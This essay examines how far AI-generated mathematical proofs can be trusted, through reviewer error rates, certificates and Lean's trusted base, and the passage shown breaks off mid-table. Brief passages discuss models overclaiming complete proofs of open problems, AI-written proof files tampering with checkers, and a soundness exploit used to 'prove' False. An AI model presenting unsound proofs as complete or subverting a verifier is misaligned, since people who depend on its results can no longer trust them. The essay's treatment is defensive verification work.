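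This part of the proof is correct. With five neighbours, one colour appears twice, and Kempe sometimes had to make two swaps at once to free that colour. Each swap is safe by itself, but if the chains cross, which they can, one swap may turn a green region red while the other turns the blue region next to it red. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890, with a map on which Kempe's method fails.

The proof was not obscure, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. A reader could keep it in mind and explain that it should work because one chain blocks another. Most readers would probably have passed the tests above, except for the test of a concrete example, and that test would have shown the mistake only on a map with crossing chains. Looking for a counterexample to the theorem would not have helped, because the theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with the help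 of a computer in 1976.

Kempe's error refutes the claim that people who understand a proof will notice what is wrong with it, but not the argument's weaker claim that they are more likely to notice than people who only check the lines. A single case could hardly refute that, and the person who found the error knew Kempe's proof well enough to see exactly when the two swaps would interfere. The error does suggest that understanding a proof gives less protection than it seems to give the person who understands it. A reader who wants that protection has to use her understanding to build the example most likely to make the proof fail.

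The fourth premise fails when there is a formal proof of the right statement. To formalize the case of five neighbours, Kempe would have had to prove that the second swap was still safe after the first, which he could not have done. A formal check therefore catches much of what a reader who doesn't understand the proof would miss in its steps.

Understanding also affects whether errors are found, because people are more willing to check a proof they can digest. Victor Wang, another of the nine commentators, thinks their checking went smoothly because the argument, once digested, took only a few pages, and that a somewhat longer version might have put people off. A 90-page proof with an eleven-case recursion may get fewer careful readers, and each may understand less of it.

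Kempe's proof was flawed, but it contained an idea that people understood and could put to good use. Heawood also used it to prove that five colours suffice for every map, since with five colours one swap is always enough. Appel and Haken used Kempe's chains too.

### What understanding adds to a true theorem

If we could be certain that the mathematician's theorem is true, then for some purposes it would not matter that nobody understands the proof. Someone deciding whether to keep looking for a faster algorithm, for example, only needs the bound.

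The best-known argument that understanding a proof matters is William Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). Thurston thought that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. He took the unease about Appel and Haken's computer proof as evidence, because he thought it came from a wish to understand why the theorem was true and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

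As a young man, Thurston proved a rapid series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers. Within a few years, most other people had left the subject. He thought this was partly because his papers gave the results without conveying the way of thinking that had led to them, so outsiders found the field hard to enter and assumed he would soon solve what remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into giving other people the background they needed. An AI system that produces correct proofs faster than anyone can absorb them could also lead people to leave a field.

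The unit distance problem shows more exactly what people can do with a proof once they understand it. The problem is to determine how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős used a square grid to get n^(1+c/log log n) pairs, which is only slightly more than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding point sets with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The best known upper bound is of order n^(4/3), so δ can be at most 1/3.

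In principle a point set is a certificate, because anyone could count the pairs. But Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI told Scientific American that the sets are too difficult to draw even for a small number of points (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). So here too we have to rely on the argument.

The main idea is to start with a lattice, which is a regular grid of points, in a space of many dimensions. The lattice is chosen so that many steps between its points have length exactly 1 when projected onto the plane. The construction then projects all the lattice points within a fixed distance of some centre. From a point far enough inside this region, each of these steps leads to another point in the region, so the two projected points are at distance 1. The share of points that lie far enough inside shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, but the number of steps can grow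 faster than this share shrinks. The average number of pairs per point then grows exponentially with the dimension. The number of points also grows exponentially, so the average can be at least a fixed power of the number of points, which is where the constant δ comes from. Erdős's grid, by contrast, stays in two dimensions and only gets larger.

Daniel Litt, who checked the proof at OpenAI's request, says he soon convinced himself that it was correct. The nine mathematicians then went further than checking. The model had built its lattices with many prime numbers, and Sawin saw that one was enough. The commentary calls the model's method "unnecessarily subtle". The mathematicians could not tell why the model had chosen one kind of number system over a simpler one, although a line in its reasoning mentions "nuisances" with the simpler kind. They could still verify the choice and replace it.

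The model's write-up gives no value for δ. In the simplified proof δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and someone who understands the last formula can see why it is so small. A parameter k controls how many unit steps the lattice has. Each added dimension multiplies the number of steps by a factor proportional to k + 1, and the bound on the number of points by a factor proportional to 101^(4k). Alon and colleagues chose k as small as possible, just past the threshold where the construction gains anything, so the gain in their formula is little more than a rounding remainder. Making k about 2.7 times larger raises δ to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ without any new idea.

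Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised δ to 0.014114. He checked what the argument needed from each step. For instance, the class number of a number system reduces the count of unit steps, and he found that a smaller quantity could replace it. He also loosened a strict condition on how certain primes factor, making it much easier to satisfy. His paper is about as long as OpenAI's and lists places where the argument is probably still wasteful, which is the kind of knowledge the mathematician lacks about her bound.

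Sawin could also say where the idea would stop working. A related problem is to find how few different distances n points can have. One could try the same kind of lattice there, but a small prime p would contribute only a factor of about 1 + 1/p in each dimension. Even if one could use all the primes up to k, these factors would multiply to something of order log k. Making the primes behave as required would cause a loss that grows exponentially in about √(k/log k), which far outweighs the gain. Here the test of predicting what breaks is applied to an open problem, where the prediction could save other people a lot of time.

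Reuse does not always require the same depth of understanding. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) is by someone who says he is not a specialist in algebraic number theory. He took Sawin's explicit criterion as given and used a computer to optimize its parameters. He checked his program by reproducing Sawin's example, then found better values. His paper also mentions that Tseng separately reported an exponent with δ = 0.03158935. Once Sawin had turned his understanding into a formula, people who did not share that understanding could improve the bound. But someone had to produce the formula first, and the model's own proof did not supply one.

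Thomas Bloom, another commentator, asks of any AI proof whether it has taught us something new about the problem. For this one he answers with a qualified yes. The proof shows that number theory is more useful for such questions than people suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of Erdős's conjecture would probably have needed.

Formal checking can itself lead to understanding. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked for help formally checking a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved in condensed mathematics, a new framework for combining algebra with topology. The proof was long and intricate, and Scholze still had some doubts about it. He suspected that nobody else had dared to go through the details. A group of mathematicians began checking it in Lean, in a project known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and verified the key result within about six months.

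Scholze wrote afterwards that he had not previously understood why the argument worked, and in particular why it had to move from the real numbers to a more complicated number system. To prove one of the lemmas, the group had to formalize a good deal of convex geometry, and this made him realize that the main step turned a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex one over the integers. If understanding a theorem means being able to say why it should be true, Scholze, one of its authors, understood this one better after the check.

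But people did that formalization, and they learned by working out what each step needed. An automated pipeline does most of this work without anyone having to learn from it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a pipeline that formalized the unit distance proof in 14,831 lines of Lean. Yuen says the Lean version of his problem gives him no understanding.

The mathematician could still get some help from her proof. She could delete a hypothesis from the Lean file and see which lemmas fail, or replace the "absolute constant" in the recursion with an explicit number and follow it through the eleven cases. If the constant stays the same at every level, she has found at least one place where the old proof lost a logarithmic factor and the new one does not.

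## Evidence short of a formal proof

The mathematician would have an easier time if her 90-page proof came with an object she could inspect. Some bounds come with one, and then nobody needs to understand how an AI system found them.

### Bounds that carry a certificate

Fitting coins around a central coin is the two-dimensional case of the kissing problem. In n dimensions, the kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. Nobody knows its value in 11 dimensions. The best known arrangement had 592 spheres until 2025, when Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found one with 593. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best.

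*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the search scored arrangements of spheres. Each sphere has radius 1 and its centre lies at distance 2 from the origin, so it touches the central sphere. Any two centres at a distance d below 2 incur a penalty of 2 − d, and a total penalty of zero means the arrangement is valid.

A computer that rounds its numbers can't reliably tell a total of zero from a very small positive one, so the score alone is not a proof. *GigaEvo* (2025), which tried the same problem, describes how AlphaEvolve's formulation avoids this by using whole-number coordinates for the directions of the spheres. Two spheres do not overlap if the angle between their directions is at least 60 degrees. For whole-number vectors u and v, this holds when u·v is zero or negative, or when 4(u·v)² ≤ |u|²|v|². Both sides of this inequality are whole numbers, so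 a computer can compare them without rounding. In the plane, (1, 0) and (1, 2) pass because 4 ≤ 5, while (1, 0) and (1, 1) fail because 4 > 2. With 593 spheres there are 175,528 pairs, and a sceptic can write a short program that tests them all in seconds.

The exact check matters because near misses are common. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) reports a set of 842 directions in 12 dimensions, one more than the 841 spheres of its main result. The closest two directions are about 59.94 degrees apart, just under the required 60. The spheres overlap by less than a thousandth of their diameter, but any overlap means the arrangement does not prove a lower bound of 842.

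The certificate for 593 proves only that the kissing number is at least 593. That is still true, although AI agents on a platform called EinsteinArena have since reached 604, according to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026). The table in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (Cohn and Li, 2024) lists 868 as the best upper bound.

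A certificate can also support a bound that covers infinitely many cases, but someone has to prove that the certificate applies to all of them. The Erdős minimum overlap problem is an example. Split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets A and B of equal size, and count how often each difference a − b occurs. Erdős asked how small the count for the most frequent difference can be. For large n the answer is a constant times n. Any good way of splitting the numbers gives an upper bound on the constant, and the best so far is about 0.38087. A lower bound has to hold for every split. Kim and Pilanci (2026), in *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, raised it from 0.379005 to 0.37912. They also raised the lower bound in a related problem from 1.28 to 1.2937, where the best upper bound is about 1.5029. Each improvement closes about 6 per cent of the gap between the bounds.

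In the limit of large n, every split yields a list of numbers that satisfies certain constraints. Their method uses a computer to minimize over all lists that satisfy those constraints, including lists that come from no split, which is easier than minimizing over splits alone. Because every list that comes from a split is included, the minimum can't be above the true one, so it is a lower bound. Adding another constraint that all lists from splits satisfy leaves fewer lists to minimize over and may raise the bound. Kim and Pilanci used two agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to look for such constraints. One proposed a constraint with a proof that it was valid, and the other checked the proof and searched for counterexamples.

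They certify the minimum using duality, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose we want to minimize x + y subject to x + 2y ≥ 4 and 2x + y ≥ 5. Multiplying each constraint by 1/3 and adding them gives x + y ≥ 3. The two multipliers are the certificate. Anyone can check them with one line of arithmetic, whether they came from a theorem, a guess or a faulty program.

In the real problem, the constraints have irrational coefficients and the multipliers come from a numerical solver, so both are slightly off. In the example, multipliers of 0.333 would give only 0.999x + 0.999y ≥ 2.997, and we would need to know how large x and y can get to bound x + y. Kim and Pilanci subtract an allowance for these errors. They compute the result in interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval certain to contain it and rounds the ends outwards at every step. They report the lower end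 of the final interval as the bound. For the overlap problem, they also divide the possible cases into boxes and certify each box separately, so a checker has to confirm that the boxes cover every case.

All of this certifies the answer to the easier problem. That answer applies to the original problem only if every constraint is valid, and Kim and Pilanci say that this part rests on proofs by the agents and review by a person, with no formal check. Their proof for the new overlap constraints shows why this part needs a careful reader. The proof uses an integral from −1 to 1 to define a matrix for each function. It assumes that the constant function 1 gives the identity matrix, but the integral as printed gives twice the identity. A factor of one half, which the paper's definition of the matrix seems to include, repairs the argument. If the program had used the wrong scaling, one constraint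 would have excluded nearly every genuine case, and the interval arithmetic would still have certified the resulting number.

A proof assistant could check this part. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a system in which Lean verifies the logic of a proof and a separate interval-arithmetic library, Arb, supplies the numerical bounds.

### Why a logarithmic gain usually has no certificate

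Kim and Pilanci bound a single number, but the mathematician's claim is about every dimension d, and a certificate for d = 10 proves nothing about d = 11. Even certificates for every d up to 1,000 would fit both d² and d²/log d, with different constants.

One finite object can sometimes prove a result for all sizes. According to DeepMind's announcement, quoted in *AlphaEvolve*, a discussion thread among Lean users (Eric and Xu, 2025), AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. Applied recursively to blocks, the 4×4 scheme multiplies matrices of any size n with about n^2.792 multiplications, compared with about n^2.807 for Strassen's. Methods with smaller exponents already existed. Sawin's criterion for the unit distance problem similarly turns a finite set of parameters into an exponent.

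In both cases the gain is a power of n because the construction is nested inside itself. Each level multiplies the gain by the same factor, and multiplying over log n levels gives a power of n. A logarithmic factor usually comes from adding about the same amount at each of log n levels, or from controlling the worst of many events at once. No single repeated object produces such a factor, so the mathematician would have to check an argument about all the levels together.

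### Four ways to check an informal proof

She could start by testing the lemmas on small cases. Testing the final bound this way is hopeless because logarithms are so hard to see in data. But suppose the "absolute constant" in the recursion actually grows by one each time m doubles. By m = 1,024 it would have grown from 1 to 11, which she would easily notice if she computed the constant itself. A test on an intermediate quantity can therefore be much more sensitive than one on the theorem. It works only if she can compute the quantity at such sizes and the small cases reach the faulty branch of the argument. Maps without crossing chains, for example, don't expose the error in Kempe's proof.

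Another check is whether the claim contradicts a known upper bound. The closer the upper bound, the more errors this check can catch. In the overlap problem, any error that raised the lower bound by more than about 0.002 would push it past the known upper bound, so the check would probably have exposed the scaling mistake described above. The gap between the bounds is much larger in the related problem. There, Kim and Pilanci's first agent at one stage considered only symmetric functions and obtained a bound of 1.344, far above the existing record. This was not a bound for the original problem, but the check would have missed the error because 1.344 is well below the upper bound of 1.5029. The gap is larger still in the mathematician's problem. Protasov's upper bound exceeds her claimed lower bound by a factor of log² d, so her claim could be too large by a factor of log d without contradicting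 the upper bound.

The error can also be in the published result. Quanta Magazine describes an AI-discovered mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper claimed could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper is mistaken. Anyone who had checked the construction against the literature would have had reason to reject it.

That paper also shows that expert readers can miss an error for thirty years, and it is often hard to get an expert to read an AI-written proof at all. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a solution to one of his favourite problems among OpenAI's manuscripts. The proof may be correct, but he said it would have gone straight into the bin if he had received it as a journal editor.

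AI models don't tire of reading, so authors increasingly ask them to review proofs, as Conitzer did. They can do this well. In Kim and Pilanci's project, the second agent spotted that the bound of 1.344 applied only to symmetric functions. But in the same message, as the paper prints it, the agent also wrongly placed 1.344 below 1.28. The Information Age article reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of OpenAI's most prominent new results, called it "a serious hallucination". The model either rejected a correct proof or found an error in a result that OpenAI had published. The article does not settle which, and someone who has only the model's verdict can't tell either.

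### What an acceptance is worth

We can work out how much a reviewer's acceptance should raise our confidence if we know how often the reviewer is wrong. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 30 per cent of candidate proofs are correct, and that a reviewer accepts 95 per cent of the correct ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones.

Out of 1,000 candidate proofs, 300 are correct and the reviewer accepts 285 of them. The other 700 are wrong and the reviewer accepts 140. So 285 of the 425 accepted proofs, or 67 per cent, are correct. The reviewer is fairly good, but a third of the accepted proofs are wrong because so many of the candidates were wrong. If only 5 per cent of the candidates were correct, an accepted proof would have a 20 per cent chance of being correct.

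A second reviewer helps a lot if her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. She accepts 28 (20 per cent) of the 140 wrong proofs that the first reviewer accepted, and about 271 of the correct ones, so the share of accepted proofs that are correct rises from 67 to 91 per cent. But if the two reviewers always agree, the share stays at 67 per cent.

Two runs of the same AI model are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that 70 of the 700 wrong proofs contain a kind of error that the model never notices, and that it accepts one in nine of the other 630 at random. It still accepts 140 wrong proofs in a single review, so nobody could tell from its overall record that it has a blind spot. After a second review, about 78 wrong proofs remain:

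| Reviews passed | Correct proofs left | Wrong proofs left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| One | 285 | 140 | 67% |
| Two, independent | 271 | 28 | 91% |
| Two that always agree | 285 | 140 | 67% |
| Two with a shared blind spot | 271 | 78 | 78% |
| Five with a shared blind spot | 232 | 70 | 77% |

After five reviews, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is slightly lower than after two, because the extra reviews reject some correct proofs and don't catch the last 70 wrong ones. For the mathematician, the error to worry about is a supposed constant that actually grows. If a model made that mistake while writing the proof, another copy of it may well miss the mistake when reviewing. A different kind of check, such as computing the constant for small m, would help her more than a tenth review.

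The calculation also assumes that someone submits each candidate once. Suppose her claim is false and an automated system keeps producing new proofs until the reviewer accepts one. If the reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of accepting each wrong proof, the chance of accepting at least one in ten independent attempts is 89 per cent. She would then receive a proof that had "passed review", and she would need to know about the other attempts to judge how weak that evidence was. Kerger's process was somewhat similar, since his prompt allowed up to 64 agents and asked for audited proofs only, but he then checked the result himself.

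### Measured error rates

It is hard to judge how realistic those inputs are because few studies have measured how often an AI system's research-level proofs are wrong. Measuring this requires experts to grade every attempt, including the bad ones.

First Proof came close to a proper test in February 2026. Mathematicians published ten problems from their own research, with the solutions still unreleased, and gave everyone a week to try them with AI. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports attempts by OpenAI, academic researchers and amateurs. Because the organizers fixed the ten problems in advance, nobody could leave out the hard ones afterwards.

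OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and judged at least five of the attempts likely to be correct, with several others still under review (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It had at first also believed its proof of the second problem, but changed its mind after the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. So of six proofs that OpenAI had believed, one turned out to be wrong. Six proofs are too few to give a useful error rate, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 64 per cent.

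The attempts were also not a representative sample of the model's output, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies, asked for clarifications after hearing from experts, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. The company acknowledges that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

Google DeepMind's study of Erdős problems had a larger sample and a worse result. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng and colleagues ran an AI agent on 700 problems that a public database listed as open. An AI verifier narrowed the output to 212 candidate solutions, and mathematicians were able to grade 200 of them. They found 137 (68.5 per cent) to be fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

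These 200 candidates had already passed an AI review, and fewer than a third were correct. If that review was as accurate as the illustrative reviewer above, about 9 per cent of candidates would have been correct before review, not 30. The rate for current models is probably better, because the study used a system from late 2025 and open problems are harder than most tasks a mathematician would give a model. But the study shows that a proof can pass an AI review and still be more likely wrong than right.

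A later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of grading by requiring formal proofs. According to Kim and Pilanci, the study's agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems with verification in Lean. This result measures how often the system succeeds, but not how often its informal proofs would be wrong, because Lean excludes incorrect proofs from the count.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

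On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the families correspond to about 9 per cent of the problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough.

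Some of the results came with Lean proofs, though the share depends on what one counts and when. Hindustan Times reports Lean proofs for 127 solved problems at the time of release, about a third of the 372. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42 per cent of the main results, a figure taken from OpenAI's repository. On either count, more than half had only an informal proof, and OpenAI warned that such results might contain errors.

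On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae credits outside experts.

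OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one outdated citation. Infobae's November article cites a report that some of the corrected papers had contained mistakes that invalidated their conclusions. It still counts three withdrawals and gives no newer total for the corrections. It also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

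Neither 3 out of 722 (0.4 per cent) nor the 2.4 per cent obtained by adding the 14 revisions is the model's error rate. The numerator counts only the errors that people have found and OpenAI has acted on, and the denominator includes many manuscripts that perhaps nobody outside the company has read closely. Three bad manuscripts would mean an error rate of 10 per cent if readers had thoroughly checked 30, but half a per cent if they had checked 600. Infobae, citing New Scientist, reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, number theory. He thought seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. He expects acceptance to take time.

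All three withdrawals also came from one wrong sign in a shared lemma, and an error in another shared lemma could lead to ten. The 14 revisions, by contrast, had different kinds of causes, but the count treats a stale citation the same as a broken proof.

The successes don't give an error rate either, even if they all hold up. To judge a new proof from this model, the mathematician would want to know how often the model is right when it presents a proof as complete. If it presented a complete proof for each of the 4,000 problems and OpenAI discarded the bad ones, most of its proofs were either wrong or not worth publishing. If it instead reported failure on the other 3,600 or so, its claims might be right nearly every time. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities, and OpenAI has not released the list of problems that the model failed to solve, which Sutherland has asked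 for. thezvi quotes a line from the prompt telling the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem is open. This instruction may well lead to more flawed proofs and fewer reports of failure.

The same gap existed in August, when OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which included Yuen's problem. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog at the time that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them (Willison, 2026).

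Failed attempts matter much less when a decisive check exists. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, tried on more than 50 problems, matched the best known result in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in 20 per cent. Those figures help in judging the search, but they don't affect whether 593 spheres fit around a central one, and neither would a million earlier failures on other problems. Failed attempts matter more for an informal proof that experts have only partly read, because it has not had a decisive check.

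To measure the error rate among the 722 manuscripts, someone would have to draw a random sample of those without formal proofs, have experts check each one completely, and publish every verdict. If a sample of 60 had no serious errors, we could be fairly confident that the rate among the rest was below about 5 per cent. The experts would have to finish checking even the unreadable manuscripts, since those may be the ones with errors.

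## What a proof assistant checks, and what must still be trusted

Expert readers cannot always finish checking a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. Like a lower bound that covers every algorithm, the conjecture covers every possible packing, so it has no certificate that anyone could inspect. The proof was hundreds of pages long and relied on extensive computer calculations. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that after four years, the twelve referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* said they were 99 per cent sure it was correct.

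That did not satisfy Hales, so in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. He and his collaborators completed it in August 2014 with two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. Belief in the theorem then depended on software rather than on whether twelve people could work through the argument. To see how much of such software we have to trust, we can look at how Lean checks a much smaller theorem.

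### From a statement to the kernel

If a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c. The counting bound for sorting relied on this fact to get from log₂(n!) to the simpler (n/2)·log₂(n/2). For natural numbers, the theorem and a proof can look like this in Lean:

```
theorem chain (a b c : Nat) (h₁ : a ≤ b) (h₂ : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c := by
  apply Nat.le_trans h₁
  exact h₂
```

The first line is the formal statement. It introduces three numbers and two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, and ends with the claim a ≤ c. The two indented lines are a tactic script, a list of instructions for building a proof. The first instruction combines a library theorem, `Nat.le_trans`, with h₁, which leaves only b ≤ c to prove. The second completes the proof by supplying h₂, which states b ≤ c.

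Lean runs the script and produces a proof term, an expression in a small logical language:

```
fun a b c h₁ h₂ => Nat.le_trans h₁ h₂
```

Every expression in this language has a type. The number 5 has the type Nat, and a proof of a ≤ b has the type "a ≤ b". A statement is therefore a type, and proving it means writing an expression of that type. The kernel checks a proof by working out its type and comparing that type with the statement.

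`Nat.le_trans` takes a proof of x ≤ y and a proof of y ≤ z, and returns a proof of x ≤ z. Since h₁ has the type a ≤ b, x must be a and y must be b. The next argument must then prove b ≤ z for some z, and h₂ proves b ≤ c, so z is c. The whole expression has the type a ≤ c, which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts it. If the script had put the hypotheses in the wrong order, h₂ would have made y equal to c. The kernel would then have rejected h₁, because the next argument would have had to prove c ≤ z and h₁ proves a ≤ b.

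A one-word script, `omega`, proves the same theorem by calling a program that searches for proofs about whole numbers. The resulting proof term looks different, but the kernel checks it by the same rules, as it would if a language model had written the script, so nobody has to trust the search program or the model. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the kernel will reject any invalid proof that faulty automation produces.

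The term for a 90-page argument is much longer, but the kernel still checks it one small expression at a time. The mathematician's failure to understand the recursion is therefore no longer a reason to doubt the result. Understanding it would have made her more likely to notice a false step, but the kernel checks every step directly.

### The trusted base

Robert Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) separates two questions. The first is whether the file contains a proof in the stated logic. A fairly simple program can check this, and a sceptic could write that program herself, so she does not need to trust the elaborate software that produced the proof. The second is whether the formal theorem is the one we wanted, and only a person who reads the theorem and its definitions can decide that.

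For Lean, the trusted base includes at least the following:

- **The logic and its axioms.** Lean proofs normally use three axioms. They allow us to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to pick an element from any collection that has one, and to treat related objects as equal when we group them together. If these and Lean's other rules contradicted each other, Lean could prove anything.
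- **The kernel.** It must apply the rules of the logic correctly.
- **The compiler and the hardware.** Someone compiled the kernel's source code into a program, and a physical machine runs it.
- **The match with the announced theorem.** Some procedure must confirm that the theorem the kernel checked is the one that the author announced, and a person must confirm that it means what the author claims.

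In practice, most problems come from unfinished proofs, software bugs and statements that do not mean what they seem to mean. Lean's logic and the hardware are less of a concern. The logic is only modestly stronger than the set theory that most mathematicians rely on, and nobody has found a contradiction in either. A random hardware error could make one run go wrong, but it is very unlikely to produce the same false acceptance on several machines.

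### Unfinished proofs and extra axioms

People working on a large formal proof need to leave gaps while they work on other parts. In Lean, they write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and Lean warns them but lets them continue. The editor shows a double blue tick beside a proved theorem, but according to Lean's reference manual, the tick also appears if the theorem uses a lemma whose own proof contains a `sorry`. If the mathematician's file had a gap in the ninth of its eleven cases, the main theorem a hundred thousand lines later could still have a tick.

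The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those that enter through its lemmas. Lean treats a `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`, so any gap left by a `sorry` appears in the list. For a finished proof, the list should contain nothing beyond the three standard axioms.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes an AI formalization project in which this check was useful. One contribution used a placeholder for a result that nobody had yet formalized. An automated tracker flagged the resulting dependence on `sorryAx`, and the team removed the contribution. The team then stated the missing result as an explicit hypothesis and began auditing the axioms in every build. A later change loosened the audit's list of allowed axioms. Another audit caught this after fourteen minutes, and the team restored the list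 and proved the missing lemma.

But the listing does not show hypotheses. A theorem of the form "if the key lemma holds, then the bound is d²" can pass with only the standard axioms, even if nobody has proved the key lemma. The software around the kernel can also give misleading results. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that in versions of Lean before 4.20.0, one command could indicate success without the usual warning even though the kernel had not verified a theorem.

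### Calculations outside the kernel

The kernel is slow at large calculations, so Lean offers a shortcut, `native_decide`, which runs a compiled program and accepts its answer through an extra axiom. Trusting a theorem proved this way means also trusting the compiler and everything the compiled program uses.

In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits used a fault in this shortcut to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that the fault occurred when cutting a one-byte piece from a string at an extremely large position. By Lean's logical definition the result is empty, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove that the piece was both empty and not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms`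 listed the extra axiom.

This matters for lower bounds because some of their proofs need very large calculations. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that any scheme of Strassen's kind for multiplying two 3×3 matrices needs at least 23 multiplications when all arithmetic is modulo 2. A known scheme uses 23, so the bound is exact. The proof must rule out every scheme with 22, and the computation took about 478,000 processor-hours, or about 55 years on a single processor.

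The paper gives a Lean proof that its checking programs are correct, then runs compiled versions of them. But Lean does not check that the compiled versions came from the definitions in the proof. In a small experiment, an out-of-date compiled version led Lean to accept a proof of `False`, the statement that has no valid proof. The paper therefore includes another formal proof, in which the kernel evaluates every check. Hales's team also used compiled checkers for one part of the Kepler proof, an enumeration of certain graphs, so that theorem depends on more than a kernel.

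### Independent checkers and comparator

Running the same proof through another kernel can help guard against a faulty one. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a checker written in Lean itself. It runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official C++ kernel and can check all of Mathlib, the shared library that most mathematics in Lean uses. Carneiro also proved parts of the checker correct. Chris Bailey wrote another checker, nanoda, in Rust.

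Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. That is true of many bugs, but it depends on how independently people wrote the versions. Carneiro's checker copies the official kernel's treatment of certain data types, so both had the same fault there in July 2026. Kernels that share code can miss the same errors, much as two runs of one AI model can.

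The mathematician also has to guard against the file, because tactic scripts can run arbitrary code while Lean builds a proof. A hostile file could tamper with the check or with her computer. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. They belong there even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because nobody has ruled out the tricks that a deceiver would use.

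For such files the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The mathematician writes her theorem in a trusted file, the challenge, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, which should keep the file's code from affecting anything else, and exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the AI's theorem matches the one in the challenge and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It then runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if she chooses, through nanoda. Rute (2025) had proposed a similar comparison in a discussion among Lean users, partly because the code behind `#print axioms` could have bugs.

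The number theory paper *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) reports a simple test of this matching. Changing a constant in the challenge for one theorem from 0.0005811 to 0.0005812 made comparator reject the proof.

### Faults found in 2026

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a kernel accept a proof of `False`. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaborative Lean project, says such bugs are rare but do exist. Any statement can be proved from `False`, so a single soundness bug could let the kernel accept both a proof that the mathematician's bound is correct and a proof that it is wrong.

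According to release notes from Lean (2026) and its later versions, the developers fixed at least five in the summer of 2026:

| Fault and date of fix | Found by | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
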